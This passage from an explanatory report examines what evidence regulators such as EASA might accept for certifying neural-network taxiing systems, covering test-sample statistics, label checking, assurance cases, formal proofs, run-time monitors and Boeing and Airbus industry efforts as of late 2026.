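It also affects the limit on new errors that EASA wants developers to calculate. The *SAVER* formula for the number of simulator runs also works for test images, but it needs independent samples, and images of one airport share the same surroundings and paint. If each of the 130 test airports counts as one sample, the measured error rate would be within about 12 percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence. If all 55,000 images were independent, the margin would be about 0.6 points. The larger margin is the safer guide to the network's performance at a new airport, but it assumes the airports were chosen at random,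 so it wouldn't apply to a small regional airport.

The quality checks create another gap. The team discarded images with missing or badly degraded runway markings. These defects often came from faults in the satellite pictures, but real paint also wears off, so a network trained on the remaining images will have seen fewer worn markings. A developer would have to exclude worn runways from the domain or collect pictures of them.

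The labels also need checking. Published runway coordinates are often several meters off, and they don't match every image source. The team therefore labeled the threshold stripes by hand in 500 overhead images, trained a detector on them and used it to locate the corners of the other runways. A systematic error in this detector would affect both the training and the test labels, so the test results wouldn't reveal it. EASA says in its conference paper that a tool needs its own qualification if people rely on its output without checking it independently. The corner detector would probably need either qualification or a check against surveyed runways.

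### Fitting the evidence into an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. For a taxiing network, the main claim might be that the aircraft stays on the pavement under the permitted conditions. Each kind of study could support a smaller claim within that argument:

| Evidence | Claim it could support | Assumption it leaves open |
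|---|---|---|
| Simulator search | Developers looked for dangerous conditions and fixed or excluded those they found | The search included every condition that matters, and the simulator resembles the real airport |
| Local robustness proof | Small changes to certain images can't shift the estimate by more than a set amount | The original estimates are accurate, and the same holds for images nobody checked |
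| Closed-loop proof | The aircraft stays within its limits from certain starting positions | The camera model can produce every image the real camera might, and the aircraft moves as the equations predict |
| Risk estimate | The chance of leaving the taxiway is below a certain figure | The test images represent real use, and one error doesn't make the next more likely |
| Run-time monitor | The aircraft slows, stops or switches control before an error does harm | The monitor notices in time, and nothing disables it together with the network |

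Perception contracts are a good way to connect these claims, because tests measure how often the estimates break the contract and a monitor can handle those cases. Suppose dangerous violations occur in one taxi run out of 1,000 and a monitor catches 99% of them. The aircraft then leaves the pavement in one run out of 100,000. But if half of the violations happen because snow hides the paint, and the monitor relies on the same paint, the rate is at least one in 2,000. Multiplying the two failure rates is only safe if the developers have looked for such common causes.

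Simulator searches mainly help define the operational design domain. Fremont and colleagues traced TaxiNet's failures to dim mornings, shadows and a runway crossing. A developer could exclude these conditions from the domain or improve the system's performance in them.

For ordinary software, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if the method never reports a property as true when it might be false. Most of the taxiing proofs are meant to meet this standard. The continuous-steering result does not meet it, because most of its uncertainty bands remain unchecked. Developers would also have to qualify a research tool like Marabou or confirm its results by other means. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is still exploring the use of formal methods on neural networks as a way to meet its objectives.

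All the evidence in an assurance case also has to concern the same system. The simulator failures, robustness proofs and closed-loop proofs in this field mostly concern different networks, so nobody can combine them into one argument. The same problem can arise with a single network, because developers often compress its weights to fit an aircraft's computer. If they round the weights to eight bits after the proof, the proof doesn't cover the network installed on the aircraft.

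Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier assurance case for collision avoidance in which the parts do fit together. It uses the complete table of correct advice as the standard of correctness. A camera-based system would need another standard, such as surveyed positions for every test image.

Regulators will also want to know what the pilot is supposed to do. EASA warns in its conference paper that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. In the previous section's example of an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots with a 5° heading error, braking has to begin before the aircraft is 6.4 m from the centerline. An aircraft that starts on the centerline reaches that distance in less than six seconds. A pilot reading a checklist may not notice in time, so the developers would need evidence about how quickly real crews react.

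### Where industry stands in late 2026

Boeing has come closest to putting camera-guided taxiing through a certification process. It describes a joint project with EASA on a system that guides an aircraft around an airport, such as from the gate to the runway. A machine-learning component detects and classifies objects and markings, and a separate control system operates the steering, brakes and thrust while the pilots supervise. According to AIN, EASA's guidance places camera-based taxiing systems at level 2.

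Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing's 2025 taxi trials used experimental machine-learning systems and were part of the EASA project, although Boeing's announcement of the trials did not mention a neural network. The trials ran on a runway at NASA's Ames center with simulated airport traffic. Boeing engineers in a trailer typed taxi instructions and sent them to the Cessna, whose crew confirmed them, then either steered by hand or switched on the automatic system. Boeing called the trials a stepping stone to more realistic airports and said only that tests on a jetliner "may be planned".

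Neither Boeing announcement mentions TaxiNet. The new system also does more, since TaxiNet only estimates two numbers and doesn't detect obstacles. The published proofs and failures for TaxiNet are therefore not evidence for or against the new system, although engineers could apply the same methods to it.

Airbus has tested vision-based control on a much larger aircraft. In its ATTOL project, which ended in 2020, an A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically using image recognition. Airbus's later Vision Landing Application was still a research project in June 2026.

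As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have certified a vision-based neural network that steers an airliner. In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that nobody had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. The first approvals will probably be for systems that warn pilots. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, lists runway-overrun alerts first, then detection of other aircraft. EASA's head of AI thought the detection system might be approved early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. There is no public confirmation of that approval, and approving a warning system would not settle what evidence a regulator would accept for steering.
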